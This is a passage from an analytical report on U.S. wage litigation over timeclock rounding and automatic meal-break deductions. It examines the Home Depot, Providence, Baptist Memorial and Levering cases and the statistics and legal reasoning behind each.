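Habit could also explain Camp's loss of 470 minutes over 1,240 shifts, which is 23 seconds a shift. Losing 3.5 minutes on 50 of every 100 shifts and gaining 3.6 minutes on 38 would produce that average. Someone who finished a few minutes past the quarter hour slightly too often could lose that much without noticing. Camp's punches could help distinguish habit from bad luck, because a habit should produce a loss in both halves of the record, whereas bad luck in the first half wouldn't make a loss in the second more likely.

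Home Depot's published averages are slight evidence that workers' habits affected their rounding errors. A pay period contained about eight shifts. If errors of the size the company reported had been independent, workers would have gained or lost about nine minutes in a typical pay period. They gained or lost about ten and a half, so a worker's errors within a pay period must have tended to go the same way. If that tendency lasted for years, more people lost as much as Camp did than would have by chance.

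Home Depot argued that each worker's gains and losses from rounding tend to average out, and it had the records to check this. But the agreed analysis covered shifts and pay periods, not individual employees, as Justice Wilson pointed out in a separate opinion in Camp's case. The figures before the court therefore couldn't show whether each worker's gains and losses had averaged out, or how many workers had lost pay overall.

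The figures are also in minutes, not dollars. California requires overtime pay after eight hours in a day. An employee who works 8 hours and 5 minutes on Monday and 7 hours and 55 minutes on Tuesday gets paid for eight hours both days. The minutes cancel, but the employee loses five minutes at time and a half and gains five at the ordinary rate. Corbin raised a version of this objection and lost. It could matter at Home Depot because the workers' surplus was so small. If shifts that lost overtime minutes outnumbered shifts that gained them by about 5 percent of all shifts, the surplus would disappear when measured in dollars.

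### Why the individual loss counted anyway

The trial judge ruled for Home Depot, noting that the See's Candy decision was binding. In October 2022 the California Court of Appeal reversed the judgment against Camp. Correa was out of the case by then, having conceded that rounding had not underpaid her.

The appeals court held that Camp could pursue the claim whether or not Home Depot's system was biased, because California law requires pay for "all hours worked" and has nothing like the federal rounding rule, which averages across employees as a group. The court did not find that the system was biased. If each worker must be paid for every minute worked, a colleague's extra pay doesn't cover what Camp is owed, so statistics about 13,387 people don't answer the claim.

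Wilson said that Camp might have regained the lost time in later pay periods, but that an employee who quit the day after the records ended would never get it back.

The court relied on two recent decisions of the California Supreme Court. In *Troester v. Starbucks* (2018), an employee had worked off the clock for a few minutes a shift, which added up to 12 hours and 50 minutes over 17 months, or $102.67. The justices refused to dismiss that amount as trivial, noting that it would pay a utility bill or buy a week of groceries. The comparison with Camp isn't perfect, because his loss was smaller and rounding sometimes added to his pay.

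*Donohue v. AMN Services* (2021) barred California employers from rounding the punches for meal breaks. Quarter-hour rounding would record a lunch from 12:07 to 12:23 as 12:00 to 12:30, turning sixteen minutes into a half hour. A longer lunch the next day doesn't make up for the lost rest, and employers owe an extra hour's pay for a short break, so the practice was unlawful even if it gave workers as a whole more paid minutes than they had worked. The justices said they had never decided whether the See's Candy standard was valid for ordinary hours.

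The *Donohue* court also questioned whether rounding was still needed. AMN's software recorded exact times and then "had to take the extra step" of rounding them, and the company switched to a system without rounding after the lawsuit began. The Camp court applied the same reasoning to Home Depot. Bybee's worry about un-rounding carries little weight here, since Home Depot's own defense depended on un-rounding more than four million shifts.

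The company also argued that 6.25 hours is easier to read on a pay stub than 6.1666. The court replied that California law doesn't put simple arithmetic ahead of full pay. Like Saint Luke's, the company argued that employees aren't always working during recorded minutes, and it added that rounding smooths out this uncertainty. The court saw no evidence for that, and Home Depot had told managers in its written procedures that punches "represent actual times that associates started and stopped working." The smoothing argument is also statistically weak, because rounding doesn't depend on whether someone took a personal call on the clock, so it adds a second error to the record without removing the first.

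The ruling is narrow. The court didn't decide whether employers may round when they can't capture exact minutes, or whether employers that can capture them must do so.

### The employers' reply

A commentary on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish, objected that the court had judged the whole system by one worker who lost pay and had ignored the other plaintiff, who was overpaid. The objection is circular, because the case was about whether to judge rounding by its effect on the group or on each worker. Two people are also far too few to show that errors even out. The sample of 13,387 is much better evidence for the company.

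A fairness argument is stronger because it holds whichever unit is right. If Home Depot has to repay everyone who lost time but can't recover anything from those who gained, it pays for the losses on top of the surplus it has already handed out, which would be asymmetric correction in the workers' favor. Employers had also relied on settled law, as the California Court of Appeal itself acknowledged when it wrote that neutral rounding had been lawful in the state for nearly a decade. RILA's *Camp v. Home Depot* (2023), a summary of a retailers' trade group's brief supporting the company, adds that regulators have long approved the practice and that it can benefit both sides.

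The argument that rounding errors even out is mostly relevant to back pay. It gives employers little reason to keep rounding, since paying by the recorded minute would eliminate both the gains and the losses from rounding.

The appeals court invited the California Supreme Court to settle the matter, and the Supreme Court agreed in February 2023 to review the case. The question is whether employers may use "neutral time-rounding practices" to calculate work time for payroll, according to the court's July list of pending cases (California Supreme Court, 2026). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns in its commentary *The Cost of Minutes* that the answer could affect thousands of employers and might apply retroactively.

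The justices had still not heard argument in Camp's case by September 8, 2026, according to Horvitz & Levy's *The court's docket still has some old undecided cases* (2026). The court had told the parties a year earlier it was ready to schedule the argument, but one side's lawyer kept asking it to avoid particular dates. The case was the oldest on the firm's list of those waiting to be argued.

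## Providence: years of approved timecards and 177,000 unpaid hours

Rounding favored the employer at Providence Health & Services, a large hospital system in Washington State, even though Providence required employees to check and correct their own time records. At Home Depot and See's Candy, rounding favored the workforce. Naomi Bennett, a former nursing assistant, sued Providence in September 2021 over rounding and missed meal breaks, and Janet Hughes, a former ultrasound technologist, joined the case later. They represented more than 33,000 hourly employees and won a judgment of almost $230 million, which Providence has taken to the state's highest court.

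### What employees confirmed

Providence used Kronos to record when employees clocked in and out. Employees had to correct any errors in their timecards and attest that they had recorded their time correctly, according to King County Superior Court's *Order Granting in Part Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2024), the ruling that found Providence liable. Payroll managers testified that the clock times were the best record of hours worked.

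But Providence didn't pay by those times. It rounded them to the nearest quarter hour first.

A hypothetical employee is scheduled from 7:00 a.m. to 7:30 p.m., with an unpaid half hour for lunch. The employee clocks in at 6:54, clocks out at 7:34 and correctly attests that these times are accurate. Kronos then rounds them to 7:00 and 7:30, and the employee loses ten minutes of pay.

The employee can't fix this by editing the card, because both clock times are already correct. Changing them to 6:52 and 7:38 would make Kronos round to 6:45 and 7:45, but that would falsify the record and add thirty minutes of pay to make up for ten. Employees could honestly attest to their timecards every day for years without catching the loss, because they were vouching for the clock times, and Kronos rounded those times afterward to calculate pay.

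Payroll staff were in a better position to notice, since Kronos stored the exact times. In *Naomi Bennett, V. Providence Health & Services*, the Washington Court of Appeals opinion, Judge Coburn (2025) cites testimony from Marne Larson, who managed Kronos at Providence. Larson's stated goal was for employees to record their hours accurately, and they mostly seem to have done so. Neither court describes a routine check that compared the recorded hours with the paid ones.

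The attestations did help the employees in court. Because the employees had vouched for their exact clock times and Providence had no other record of when they worked, the trial judge accepted those times as the hours worked.

### How much time rounding removed

Brian Kriegler, the employees' expert, compared the exact and rounded times. About 70 percent of employees had lost time, and about 71 percent had lost wages. After subtracting the time that rounding had added, he found a net loss of 176,926 hours, worth $7.18 million, or 6.46 hours and $262 per person. Bennett had lost $157.40 and Hughes $487.99.

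Gupta Wessler's *Respondents' Supplemental Brief* (2026), which the employees' lawyers filed in the state Supreme Court, presents this as a loss over a five-year class period. But the period began in September 2018 and Providence generally stopped rounding in November 2020, so nearly all of the loss must have built up in a little over two years. Someone who worked that whole time and lost the average amount would have lost about three hours a year, or just over a minute per shift if they worked three twelve-hour shifts a week.

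Providence's expert, Deepak Goel, counted shifts instead of hours. Rounding took time from 40.1 percent of shifts, added time to 25.3 percent and left 34.5 percent unchanged. Providence used these figures to argue that rounding had helped employees or made no difference on 59.9 percent of shifts. The first judge in the Saint Luke's case had accepted the same grouping. The trial judge in Seattle considered Goel's figures together with Kriegler's totals and concluded that the errors had not evened out.

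Goel also found 345 job titles for which rounding was neutral or favored the employees. The employees' lawyers reply that, even in Goel's breakdown, employees in most job titles and at most locations lost time overall. Some of the exceptions may be jobs that are easier to leave on time, and others may be due to chance, especially for job titles with few employees. The courts didn't have to resolve this because they treated the employees as one class under one rounding policy, and Providence didn't appeal the class certification.

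### Coffee before the huddle

Providence had a better argument about the minutes before a shift. Goel calculated that early clock-ins accounted for 75 percent of the time Providence gained from rounding, before subtracting the time it gave back. Providence argued that if those early minutes weren't work, rounding had given employees an average of 1.36 extra minutes per shift.

Leaving out some minutes can reverse the result. Suppose an employee clocks in four minutes early on Monday and four minutes late on Tuesday, and leaves on time both days. If all time on the clock is work, rounding removes four minutes on Monday and adds four on Tuesday. But if the employee spent Monday's four minutes getting coffee, rounding removed no working time on Monday and still added four minutes on Tuesday.

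Unlike Saint Luke's, Providence pressed this argument in court and offered testimony. Nina Boshart, who supervised Bennett, said that nursing assistants could clock in up to seven minutes early as a convenience, and used the time to get a snack, put away their things or chat. Their work began with a team huddle at the start of the shift. Until an outgoing assistant handed over patients, Boshart said, "there is literally no work for them to do."

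But managers testified that anyone on the clock had to follow a supervisor's orders. One nursing manager described the seven minutes as time to put belongings away and get ready for the huddle, which sounds at least partly like preparation for work. According to Gupta Wessler, Providence also disciplined an employee for badging in early without reporting to the unit.

Under Washington's rules, hours worked include all time an employee is "on duty" at the workplace with the employer's permission or at its direction. Courts consider how much control the employer has, and idle time can count. As Coburn explains, state troopers were on duty during lunch because they had to stay reachable by radio, but workers who read, played cards and napped on a ferry to their jobs were not. Both courts decided that Providence employees were on duty as soon as they clocked in. State guidance also advises employers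 not to let people clock in early for their own convenience, so Providence could have avoided the problem by restricting when people could clock in.

The ruling settles who was on duty, but not how much of the early time employees spent doing tasks. They probably spent some of the 177,000 hours drinking coffee and talking. Washington law still required Providence to pay for that time, but the federal rule on early punches might not have. Whether all of the lost time counts as an error therefore depends partly on which law applies.

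Providence also gave employees a reason to come early. According to the employees' brief, Providence could discipline or even fire people for clocking in a few minutes late, and rounding was "strictly for pay purposes" and did not excuse lateness. Like other strict attendance policies, this would tilt the rounding in the employer's favor. The brief also notes that Providence has dropped its argument about pre-shift time and now argues only that the rounding was neutral.

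### The missing second meal break

Washington requires employers to give a 30-minute meal break for every five hours of work, so someone who works more than ten hours should usually get two. The employer has to make sure the breaks happen, not just allow them. An employee can choose to waive a break.

Kronos recorded no second break on 99.4 percent of Providence's eligible shifts. There were more than 3.7 million shifts of over ten hours, according to Gupta Wessler. Providence's policy required people to clock out for a second break, and its own meal-break expert, Robert Crandall, agreed that few shifts had a second break on record.

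The schedule included the first half-hour break, so a twelve-hour shift lasted twelve and a half hours from start to finish. Kronos deducted the half hour automatically, and an employee who worked through the break had to cancel the deduction. Anyone who wanted a second break had to arrange it with a supervisor, clock out and back in, and stay until thirteen hours after the shift began.

Heidi Hansen, a manager at Providence's St. Peter Hospital, talked to human resources about building two breaks into the twelve-hour shift, but the department decided that employees who wanted the second break would have to stay for thirteen hours. None of Hansen's staff wanted to, so they ate between patients instead, while Providence paid them for the time.

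When employees clocked out, Kronos gave them three possible answers about meals:

- they had not worked more than five hours;
- they had worked more than five hours and Providence had provided their "meal period(s)";
- they had worked more than five hours and Providence had not provided them.

Someone who got one break in a twelve-hour shift had no accurate answer to choose. Jennifer Bishop, who directed payroll, pointed out that the missing break would still show up in the clock times. Providence could therefore have found the problem by counting second breaks in records it already had. Finding the rounding loss took a large calculation, but checking a few dozen twelve-hour timecards would probably have been enough to find this problem.

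Kronos could do this automatically. In California, Providence had set it up to add an hour's pay whenever an employee didn't clock out for a required meal. Larson testified that nothing technical prevented Providence from using the same setting in Washington, and that it had chosen not to.

The missing break was hardly a software error. Kronos recorded correctly that people were working, and Providence paid them for that time. An automatic deduction for a second break would have cost many employees half an hour's pay for a break they never took. The employees lost rest, which the jury instructions valued at an extra 30 minutes of pay, at the overtime rate where that applied.

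Providence argued, plausibly, that many employees had preferred to skip the break and go home earlier, and that others had eaten during paid downtime. Keegan Fisher, a human resources executive, called the single break a "decades long norm" and believed that health care workers generally didn't want to stay for the thirteenth hour. The 99.4 percent figure counts shifts without a recorded second break, so it doesn't prove that nobody ate.

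But several witnesses, including employees in the class, didn't know that a second break was required or when it applied, so they couldn't have chosen to give it up. The break posters at Providence didn't explain it. Providence also had little evidence about how many employees had taken paid breaks. Crandall's analysis of gaps in their work could show that they had chances to eat, but not that they took them.

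### The 387 waivers

Providence told the court that it had written waivers of the second break from 387 people. That is about 1.5 percent of the 25,914 employees in the meal-break class. The trial judge wrote that the waivers could cover "0.014 percent" of the class, evidently forgetting to convert the fraction, 0.0149, into a percentage. The judge's figure was about a hundred times too low.

The appeals court quoted the figure without correcting it and ruled that it didn't need to decide whether the judge had drawn the wrong conclusion from the waivers. It also found that Providence had filed copies of waivers for only six people at that stage. The mistaken figure doesn't seem to have affected the outcome, since 98.5 percent of the class would still have had no waiver. The jury later heard the evidence on waivers and attributed $1.3 million of the $90.3 million in damages, also about 1.5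 percent, to breaks that employees had knowingly given up.

Providence also relied on union contracts. It gave examples of language from 30 contracts covering about 12,333 employees. Only one, covering roughly 1,506 people at Sacred Heart Medical Center, expressly waived the second break. The courts held that even this waiver didn't count, because a union can't give up an individual employee's right to a meal break under Washington law.

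One of the written waivers had Hughes's name on it. Providence found it in August 2023, nearly two years into the case. The judge ruled that Hughes's own meal-break claim needed a trial, and the employees' lawyers dropped it. Bennett continued to represent the class.

### Why the rounding stopped

Providence generally stopped rounding in November 2020, ten months before Bennett sued. According to Gupta Wessler, it did so after an internal analysis meant to "remediate legal risk of liability."

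This is the best evidence in the case that Providence's own staff caught the problem, but it is limited. The quoted phrase comes from the other side's lawyers, who don't explain in their brief what prompted the analysis or what it found. Someone may have compared the exact and rounded times and found that employees were losing pay. Or Providence's lawyers may have read about other hospitals' lawsuits and decided, without calculating anything, that rounding wasn't worth the risk.

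Providence didn't need a lawsuit of its own to change the rule, but the stated concern was liability, so the possibility of a lawsuit probably mattered. Ending the practice didn't settle what Providence owed for earlier shifts, which a jury decided in 2024.

### The withdrawn defense

Washington law doubles the unpaid wages when an employer withholds them willfully. An employer can avoid the doubling by showing that it was careless, or that it genuinely and reasonably believed it didn't owe the money.

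Providence first claimed that it had believed in good faith that its policies were legal. The employees asked for evidence of what it had known and believed. Providence refused to hand over some documents, arguing that they were confidential communications with its lawyers. The employees replied that Providence couldn't rely on its beliefs while withholding documents that might reveal them.

In 2023 Providence withdrew its good-faith defense, saying the defense wasn't necessary. Providence could then keep the privileged documents private because they were no longer in dispute. It later tried to bring the defense back, but the trial judge held it to the withdrawal and found that it had acted willfully. The appeals court agreed, reasoning that Providence had left no basis for a jury to find that it genuinely believed it didn't owe the wages.

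The courts found willfulness because Providence had the burden of disproving it and had given up its means of doing so. They did not rely on a memo in which an executive noticed the underpayment and decided to continue it, so the word "willful" can mislead. A company may want to protect its lawyers' advice even when that advice is harmless, which makes the withdrawal only weak evidence that Providence knew about the underpayment. The private documents might have shown whether anyone noticed the loss before 2020 and what they did about it.

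### Where the $230 million came from

The jury decided the damages in April 2024. King County Superior Court's *Judgment*, entered the following month, doubled the awards and added interest, for a total of $229,579,095.62. The two class awards account for almost all of it:

| Millions of dollars, rounded | Rounding | Second meal break |
|---|---|---|
| Jury award, after subtracting waivers | 9.3 | 89.0 |
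| Doubling for willfulness | 9.3 | 89.0 |
| Interest | 4.0 | 29.0 |
| Total | 22.6 | 206.9 |

About 90 percent of the money is for missed meal breaks, though readers of the news coverage could easily think otherwise. *Wash. Hospital System Can't Undo $230M Wage Suit Loss* (Spezzamonte, 2025) and *Wash. High Court To Review $230M Hospital Wage Suit Award* (Adlin, 2026) both mention the rounding first. Before doubling and interest, rounding cost employees a few hundred dollars each on average, while the meal-break award averaged about $3,400 per person.

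The jury's rounding award was also about 30 percent higher than the $7.18 million net loss in the judge's January order. Coburn doesn't explain the difference.

The appeals court upheld the entire judgment on October 27, 2025. Providence had argued that employees waived the second break by their conduct, and the trial judge ruled that it raised this defense too late. The appeals court agreed with Providence on one point, that this ruling was wrong, but it found too little evidence for the defense to change the result.

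The Washington Supreme Court agreed to review the case in April 2026. According to the employees' brief, Providence argues that a jury should have decided whether the rounding was neutral, and that the lower courts in effect made employers automatically liable whenever most of their employees lose time. It also argues that federal labor law lets unions bargain over meal breaks, and that the class shouldn't have won without a trial when Hughes's claim needed one. Providence objects to the doubled damages on the grounds that it applied its policies openly and employees kept working under them.

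The argument about the jury would be stronger if Providence had offered a competing total showing that employees broke even on all their recorded time. Its expert's figures for shifts also showed more losses than gains, and the calculation that favored employees left out the early minutes. The meal-break arguments involve more money, because a complete loss on rounding alone would cost Providence about $23 million. News outlets had not reported a decision by early December 2026.

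## Baptist Memorial and Levering: automatic meal deductions that workers must reverse themselves

The missing second meal break at Providence was visible in the clock times, but a missed first break was not, because Kronos deducted that half hour automatically.

The main check on such a deduction is an exception report, which the person who lost the pay has to file. There are four possible outcomes:

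| | Worker files a report | Worker files nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Took the full break | Employer pays for a half hour of rest | Pay is correct |
| Worked through the break | Pay is correct, if a supervisor enters the report | Employer gets a half hour of free work |

Payroll records are identical whether a worker took lunch or worked through it and didn't reverse the deduction. The system counts lunch as taken unless the worker reports otherwise, even if the worker forgot the form or had never heard of it.

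Missed breaks are common in nursing. Truthout's *Cheating workers out of wages is easier than ever*, a reprint of Tippett's 2018 article for The Conversation, cites studies suggesting that nurses get no break at all in about 10 percent of shifts and aren't relieved of duty for breaks in about 40 percent. At the 10 percent rate, a nurse who works 150 shifts a year would miss 15 lunches entirely.

As reviewers, workers have the advantage over supervisors and payroll clerks of knowing whether they took lunch and wanting the money. But each report of a missed lunch recovers only half an hour's pay, and the employer decides how hard it is to file one. In the lawsuits that Tippett read, employees complained that they were not allowed to cancel the deduction themselves and had to fill out an extra paper form.

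### The nurse who stopped using the log

Margaret White worked in the emergency department of a Baptist Memorial hospital from 2005 to 2007. She had no scheduled lunch and ate when the work allowed, but the hospital automatically deducted a meal break from every shift of six hours or more. When she started, she signed a statement that she understood the policy. If work interrupted her break, she had to write the time in an exception log to get paid for it.

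The log worked at least some of the time. Baptist paid White when her whole unit missed lunch and she logged it, and at least once when she alone had missed a break. When she reported other payroll errors to a nurse manager, the hospital fixed them immediately. But White testified that she wasn't paid for other missed lunches, and she eventually stopped using the log. She didn't ask the nurse manager to correct the lunches she hadn't logged because she felt it would be "an uphill battle." After she sued in 2008, she couldn't say which lunches had gone unpaid.

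The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the hospital by two votes to one. Judge Siler (2012) wrote in *Margaret White v. Baptist Memorial Health Care Co* that an employer with a reasonable process for reporting unpaid work isn't liable when an employee fails to follow it. Liability depends on what the employer knew or should have known, and a worker who ignores the process keeps the employer from finding out about the unpaid work.

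White had told her supervisors and the human resources department that she wasn't getting her breaks. Siler didn't consider this enough, because White had never told them that she wasn't getting paid for the missed ones, and for all they knew she was filling in the log.

Siler relied partly on *Hertz v. Woodbury County* (2009). Police officers in that case argued that their county should have noticed their unpaid overtime because its dispatch system recorded when they went on and off duty. The court held that the county didn't have to "weed through" dispatch records when it had an overtime form that the officers regularly used. It also declined to make the county prove that officers hadn't worked during meals, because that would "perversely incentivize employers to keep closer tabs on employees." This is a serious argument for exception reports, since workers know whether they worked through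 lunch, and an employer that had to find out independently might start monitoring their breaks.

Judge Karen Nelson Moore dissented. White had testified that she entered some missed lunches in the log and still didn't get paid. A jury that believed her could have found that Baptist knew about the work from its own log. Siler wrote that Baptist paid White each time she used the log. The hospital could have settled the question by comparing all her entries with her paychecks, but Moore pointed out that it produced only one log and evidence that it had paid her that one time.

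Moore also thought that White's supervisors knew enough to realize she was missing lunches. One of them told her that a break of fifteen or twenty minutes counted as lunch because "you got a bite." White complained to another supervisor, to the director of the emergency room and on employee surveys, but no one responded by telling her to sign the log. Supervisors in other parts of Baptist did tell employees to record missed lunches, and some departments gave employees a copy of the log each pay period to review and sign. Unlike a police officer on patrol, White worked on a hospital floor, always under the supervision of a charge nurse or someone else.

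Moore's argument for a trial seems stronger, because the two opinions disagree about whether the log had failed, and a court isn't supposed to settle a factual dispute without a trial. White might still have lost in front of a jury, since she knew how the log worked, had received money through it and had no dates for the lunches she was claiming. Because her own claim failed, she couldn't represent the coworkers who had joined the suit.

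### 883 pages after two years of silence

Levering Regional Health Care Center, a residential care facility in Missouri, deducted a half-hour lunch from its nursing staff's time sheets every day. An employee who missed lunch had to submit a Temporary Time Sheet signed by a supervisor. Levering had never put this policy in writing.

Anne Thomas, an investigator for the US Department of Labor, examined the period from February 2018 to February 2020 and interviewed more than 40 employees. Many said they never got lunch or that work often interrupted it. More than a dozen said nobody was available to take over for them. Five of the nineteen people Thomas asked about the form didn't know about it, including one who supervised all the nursing staff on the floor.

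The department sued and asked for every form that employees had submitted. Levering produced none from the two years that Thomas had examined. It did produce 883 pages from a later period, August 19, 2022, to January 3, 2023.

That is more than six pages a day. At the same rate, the staff would have filed about 4,700 pages during the audit period. Even at one percent of that rate, they would have filed about 47, so chance does not plausibly explain a count of zero. Either conditions at the facility changed, staff became much more willing or able to use the form, or the earlier forms disappeared.

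A federal district judge ruled for Levering in October 2023, citing the policy and the employees' failure to use it. In March 2025 the Eighth Circuit reversed that decision, two to one, in *Vince Micone v. Levering Regional Health Care Center*. Judge Kelly wrote the opinion, and Judge Gruender, who had written the Saint Luke's decision, joined it.

Kelly accepted that an employer ordinarily isn't responsible for unreported work if it has a reasonable process for reporting it. But employees must at least know that the process exists and how to use it, and the employer can't discourage them from using it. Because the policy hadn't changed between the two periods, a jury could take the sudden appearance of hundreds of forms as evidence that Levering hadn't properly told its staff about it earlier. The five employees who didn't know about the form supported that reading. One of them was a supervisor,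 and the form required a supervisor's signature.

Levering suggested that employees missed more lunches because they worked harder during the pandemic. Kelly replied that the later forms dated from well after the height of COVID-19, so a jury could conclude that the facility was short of staff regardless of the pandemic. The company's lawyer, Andy Martone, told the appeals judges that the earlier forms had gone missing after the human resources director left. He argued that failing to find the records "doesn't prove there were no records," according to McKnight's, a trade publication on long-term care. One judge called it "suspicious" that the forms had suddenly shown up after the audit.

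The lost-forms explanation could help or hurt the company. Forms signed by supervisors would show that the staff knew how to report missed lunches, but also that Levering knew they were working through them. The company's defense would depend on whether it had paid for those lunches. If it had reversed hundreds of deductions, its payroll records should show the added half hours even without the forms. Kelly doesn't mention any such payments.

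Judge Grasz, dissenting, thought the majority should have asked whether employees knew about the policy and when to use it, and fourteen of the nineteen did. The department had no evidence that Levering had secretly destroyed requests, and Grasz didn't think a few uninformed employees justified a trial.

The majority's explanation has a gap, because fourteen of the nineteen workers interviewed knew about the form. If only a quarter of the staff didn't know about it, that should have reduced the number of forms by about a quarter, not to zero. Some of the fourteen may have learned about the form only after the audit period, since Thomas didn't begin the interviews until March 2020, and others may have decided it wasn't worth the trouble. But Grasz doesn't explain why people who knew about the form, and who said they often worked through lunch, never filed one. The majority only needed a reasonable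 reading to send the case to a jury, and it met that fairly low bar.

The case went back to the district judge, who in August 2025 refused to end it without a trial. The ruling also kept Reliant Care, the company that managed Levering, in the case. Buchalter's *Chavez-Deremer v. Levering Regional Health Care* (2025) reports that Reliant had created the missed-meal policy, trained the human resources staff to apply it, processed the payroll and monitored hours to keep departments within budget. The company that designed the procedure for recovering lost pay therefore had a reason to keep paid hours down. Bloomberg Law's *DOL Beats Missouri Nursing Home’s Bid for Wage Win on Second Try* (2025) adds that the judge saw enough evidence of willful violations for a trial.

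Levering asked the judge to reinstate the earlier ruling for the years after the audit, when employees were using the form. The judge refused on September 19, according to Buchalter's *Chavez-DeRemer v. Levering Regional Health Care Center* (2025). Six days later the companies agreed to pay $380,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOL, Nursing Home Operator Reach Deal to End Fair Wages Case* (2025), so no jury decided why the forms were missing.

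### Is it worth an employer's while to look?

Kelly cited the Baptist decision with approval, so the two courts agree on the basic rule. They differ in how much an employer can conclude from a worker's silence. White had used the log before, which made it easier to treat her later silence as a choice. At Levering, there was no record of anyone using the form for two years.

Siler and Kelly also approached the employer's knowledge differently. Siler asked whether Baptist should have known that White wasn't getting paid for missed lunches. In *Perry v. City of New York* (2023), another appeals court held that it's enough for the employer to know about the work. Kelly didn't have to choose between these tests, because when the deduction is automatic, a manager who knows that an aide worked through lunch and that no form came in also knows that the aide lost the pay.

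Suppose 200 nurses at a hospital each miss 15 lunches a year, and each missed lunch is worth $20 in overtime. The hospital owes them $60,000. If they report a third of the missed lunches, it pays $20,000 and keeps $40,000. It could find the rest by spending $10,000 to compare patient charts with the deductions, but it would then have to pay the other $40,000.

If a reporting process fully protects the hospital, this search costs it $50,000 a year, including the extra wages, and saves it nothing. The search might even create liability, since the hospital would then know about any missed lunch it chose not to pay for. If the hospital can still be liable for lunches that workers didn't report, it risks owing the $40,000 later, normally doubled under federal law to $80,000. On money alone, the search is then worthwhile only if the chance of having to pay exceeds 62.5 percent (50,000 ÷ 80,000).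 Legal fees would lower that threshold, and some employers would search because they want to pay people correctly. But even under the stricter approach, an employer has only a weak financial reason to look if workers seldom sue.

Levering's approach does give employers a better reason to make sure staff know about the form, which costs much less than searching charts. But the 883 pages of later forms hurt Levering because they made the earlier lack of forms look strange. An employer that fixes a neglected reporting process may produce similar evidence against itself, which it would avoid by leaving the process alone. Under Grasz's approach, the later forms wouldn't have mattered as long as most employees had heard of the policy.

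### Why workers don't report missed breaks

A 2023 Washington State law requires hospitals to record missed meal and rest breaks and report the totals to the state every quarter. In the first reports, 38 of 44 hospitals said staff had received at least 90 percent of their breaks (Giordano 2024, *Most WA nurses report getting breaks*).

Trevor Gjendem, a nurse at a Providence hospital that reported 93.5 percent, didn't believe the figure. Gjendem told Giordano that many nurses say they got their breaks to avoid questions from supervisors, and that nobody wants to be the one who keeps reporting missed breaks. Taking a break can also mean handing patients to a "break buddy," a colleague who then has about twice as many to care for. Pamela Chandran of the Washington State Nurses Association, a union, said nurses skip or shorten breaks to avoid burdening coworkers.

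In a later union survey of nurses, 76 percent of the 266 respondents said they had missed a break without filing a report, and only 19 percent said someone consistently relieved them for breaks (Brigham, 2025, *Truth or theater?*). In the second quarter of 2025, meanwhile, 43 of 45 hospitals reported rates above 90 percent.

The survey is good evidence that nurses don't report some missed breaks, but it can't show how many. A nurse who was due 500 breaks in a year, missed 30 and reported none of them would count toward the 76 percent despite getting 94 percent of the breaks. People with complaints may also have been more likely to answer a union's survey. Darcy Jaffe of the state hospital association said the first quarter's figures were what she expected and could reassure staff that most people were getting their breaks.

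One hospital, Kaiser Permanente Central Hospital, did report a low rate at first, 64.9 percent. A spokesperson attributed it to a stricter definition of a missed break than the state required. Kaiser declined to give the definition, but said it would follow the state's guidance more closely and expected a higher rate. Three quarters later, no reporting hospital was below 87 percent, so Kaiser's rate must have risen by at least 22 percentage points. The totals don't show how much of the increase came from additional breaks and how much from a looser definition.

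Hospitals now have a financial reason to prefer the looser one, because each missed break that nurses report moves a hospital closer to a fine. Since July 2026 the state has had to penalize large hospitals that fall below 80 percent. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report* lists penalties of up to $20,000, which double if a hospital incurs them for a third consecutive quarter.

Confusing instructions can also keep people from reporting missed breaks. In *Walker v. Osterman Propane LLC et al*, a suit by delivery drivers, one time sheet stated only that the company deducted lunch hours. Another from the same branch added that drivers could prevent the deduction by writing "NO LUNCH." Others didn't mention a deduction. One instruction required a manager to approve a "NO LUNCH" entry in advance, which is hard when a driver doesn't know until the afternoon that there was no time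 to stop. Still, some drivers seem to have reported a missed break just by leaving the lunch column blank.

Errors can also go uncorrected after someone reports them properly. At an assisted living home in Michigan, a manager regularly noted on the timecards when employees had worked through their breaks. The owner ignored the notes and didn't pay for the time, according to the U.S. Department of Labor (2023). This reviewer worked for the operator and caught the errors, but had no authority over the payroll.

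### Proving a lunch that nobody recorded

In the rounding cases, experts could subtract the paid time from the exact time because the software had kept both. They can't do this with an automatic meal deduction because the clock doesn't record the lunch. The only entry is the thirty minutes the software deducted, which is the same whether or not the worker ate.

Levering argued that it had kept payroll records and that the Labor Department had to prove specific amounts. Kelly answered that the records already contained the deduction, so they were wrong if employees had worked through lunch.

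The Supreme Court dealt with inadequate records in *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946). Employers have a legal duty to keep accurate records of hours, and the Court didn't want workers to lose everything because an employer had failed to do so. Congress overrode another part of the decision the next year, but courts still use its method of proof. Chief Judge Chagares (2026), in *Secretary United States Department of Labor v. Comprehensive Healthcare Management Services LLC*, sets out the steps:

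1. The worker offers enough evidence to show the amount of unpaid work "as a matter of just and reasonable inference."
2. The employer can respond with the precise amount, or with evidence that the inference is unreasonable.
3. If the employer does neither, the court may award damages even if they are only approximate.

Suppose an aide works 240 shifts a year and testifies to having missed lunch on about three shifts in five. That makes 144 half-hour lunches, or 72 hours. At an overtime rate of $27 an hour, the employer would owe $1,944. If the aide actually missed lunch on two shifts in five, the correct figure would be $1,296. The employer could try to prove the lower figure with schedules showing when someone was available to relieve the aide. Otherwise the court can accept the aide's estimate, and the employer bears the risk that it's too high.

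The estimate still has to be credible. Kelly contrasted the evidence against Levering with that in an earlier case, where an employee gave contradictory totals and couldn't explain them. *Mt. Clemens* also doesn't help a worker prove that the employer knew about the work. White lost on that issue, so the court never had to estimate how many lunches she had missed.

In Chagares's case, Comprehensive Healthcare ran 15 nursing and care facilities in Pennsylvania and deducted meal breaks automatically. The trial judge found that its process for getting the pay back put the burden on employees and was "not remotely accurate." Fourteen employees testified that they had regularly worked through lunch without pay, and a regional consultant for the company, who visited many of the facilities, said the same.

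In June 2026 the appeals court upheld the meal-break findings over the company's objection that a few witnesses couldn't speak for nearly 6,000 people. The court noted that the witnesses came from different facilities and told consistent stories. The trial judge had also not assumed that everyone missed lunch every day, and the Labor Department's damages model accounted for employees who hadn't worked through their breaks. The total award of $35.8 million also covered several other violations, and the court sent part of the case back.

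The same ruling limited what workers can recover. Suppose an aide works 41.5 hours in a week, including five missed lunches, and gets paid for 39. Under the decision, the FLSA covers the 1.5 hours above 40 but not the hour between 39 and 40, as long as the aide's average pay stays above the minimum wage. The aide would have to seek pay for that hour under state law. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether the FLSA covers unpaid hours below 40 in weeks when an employee also works overtime.

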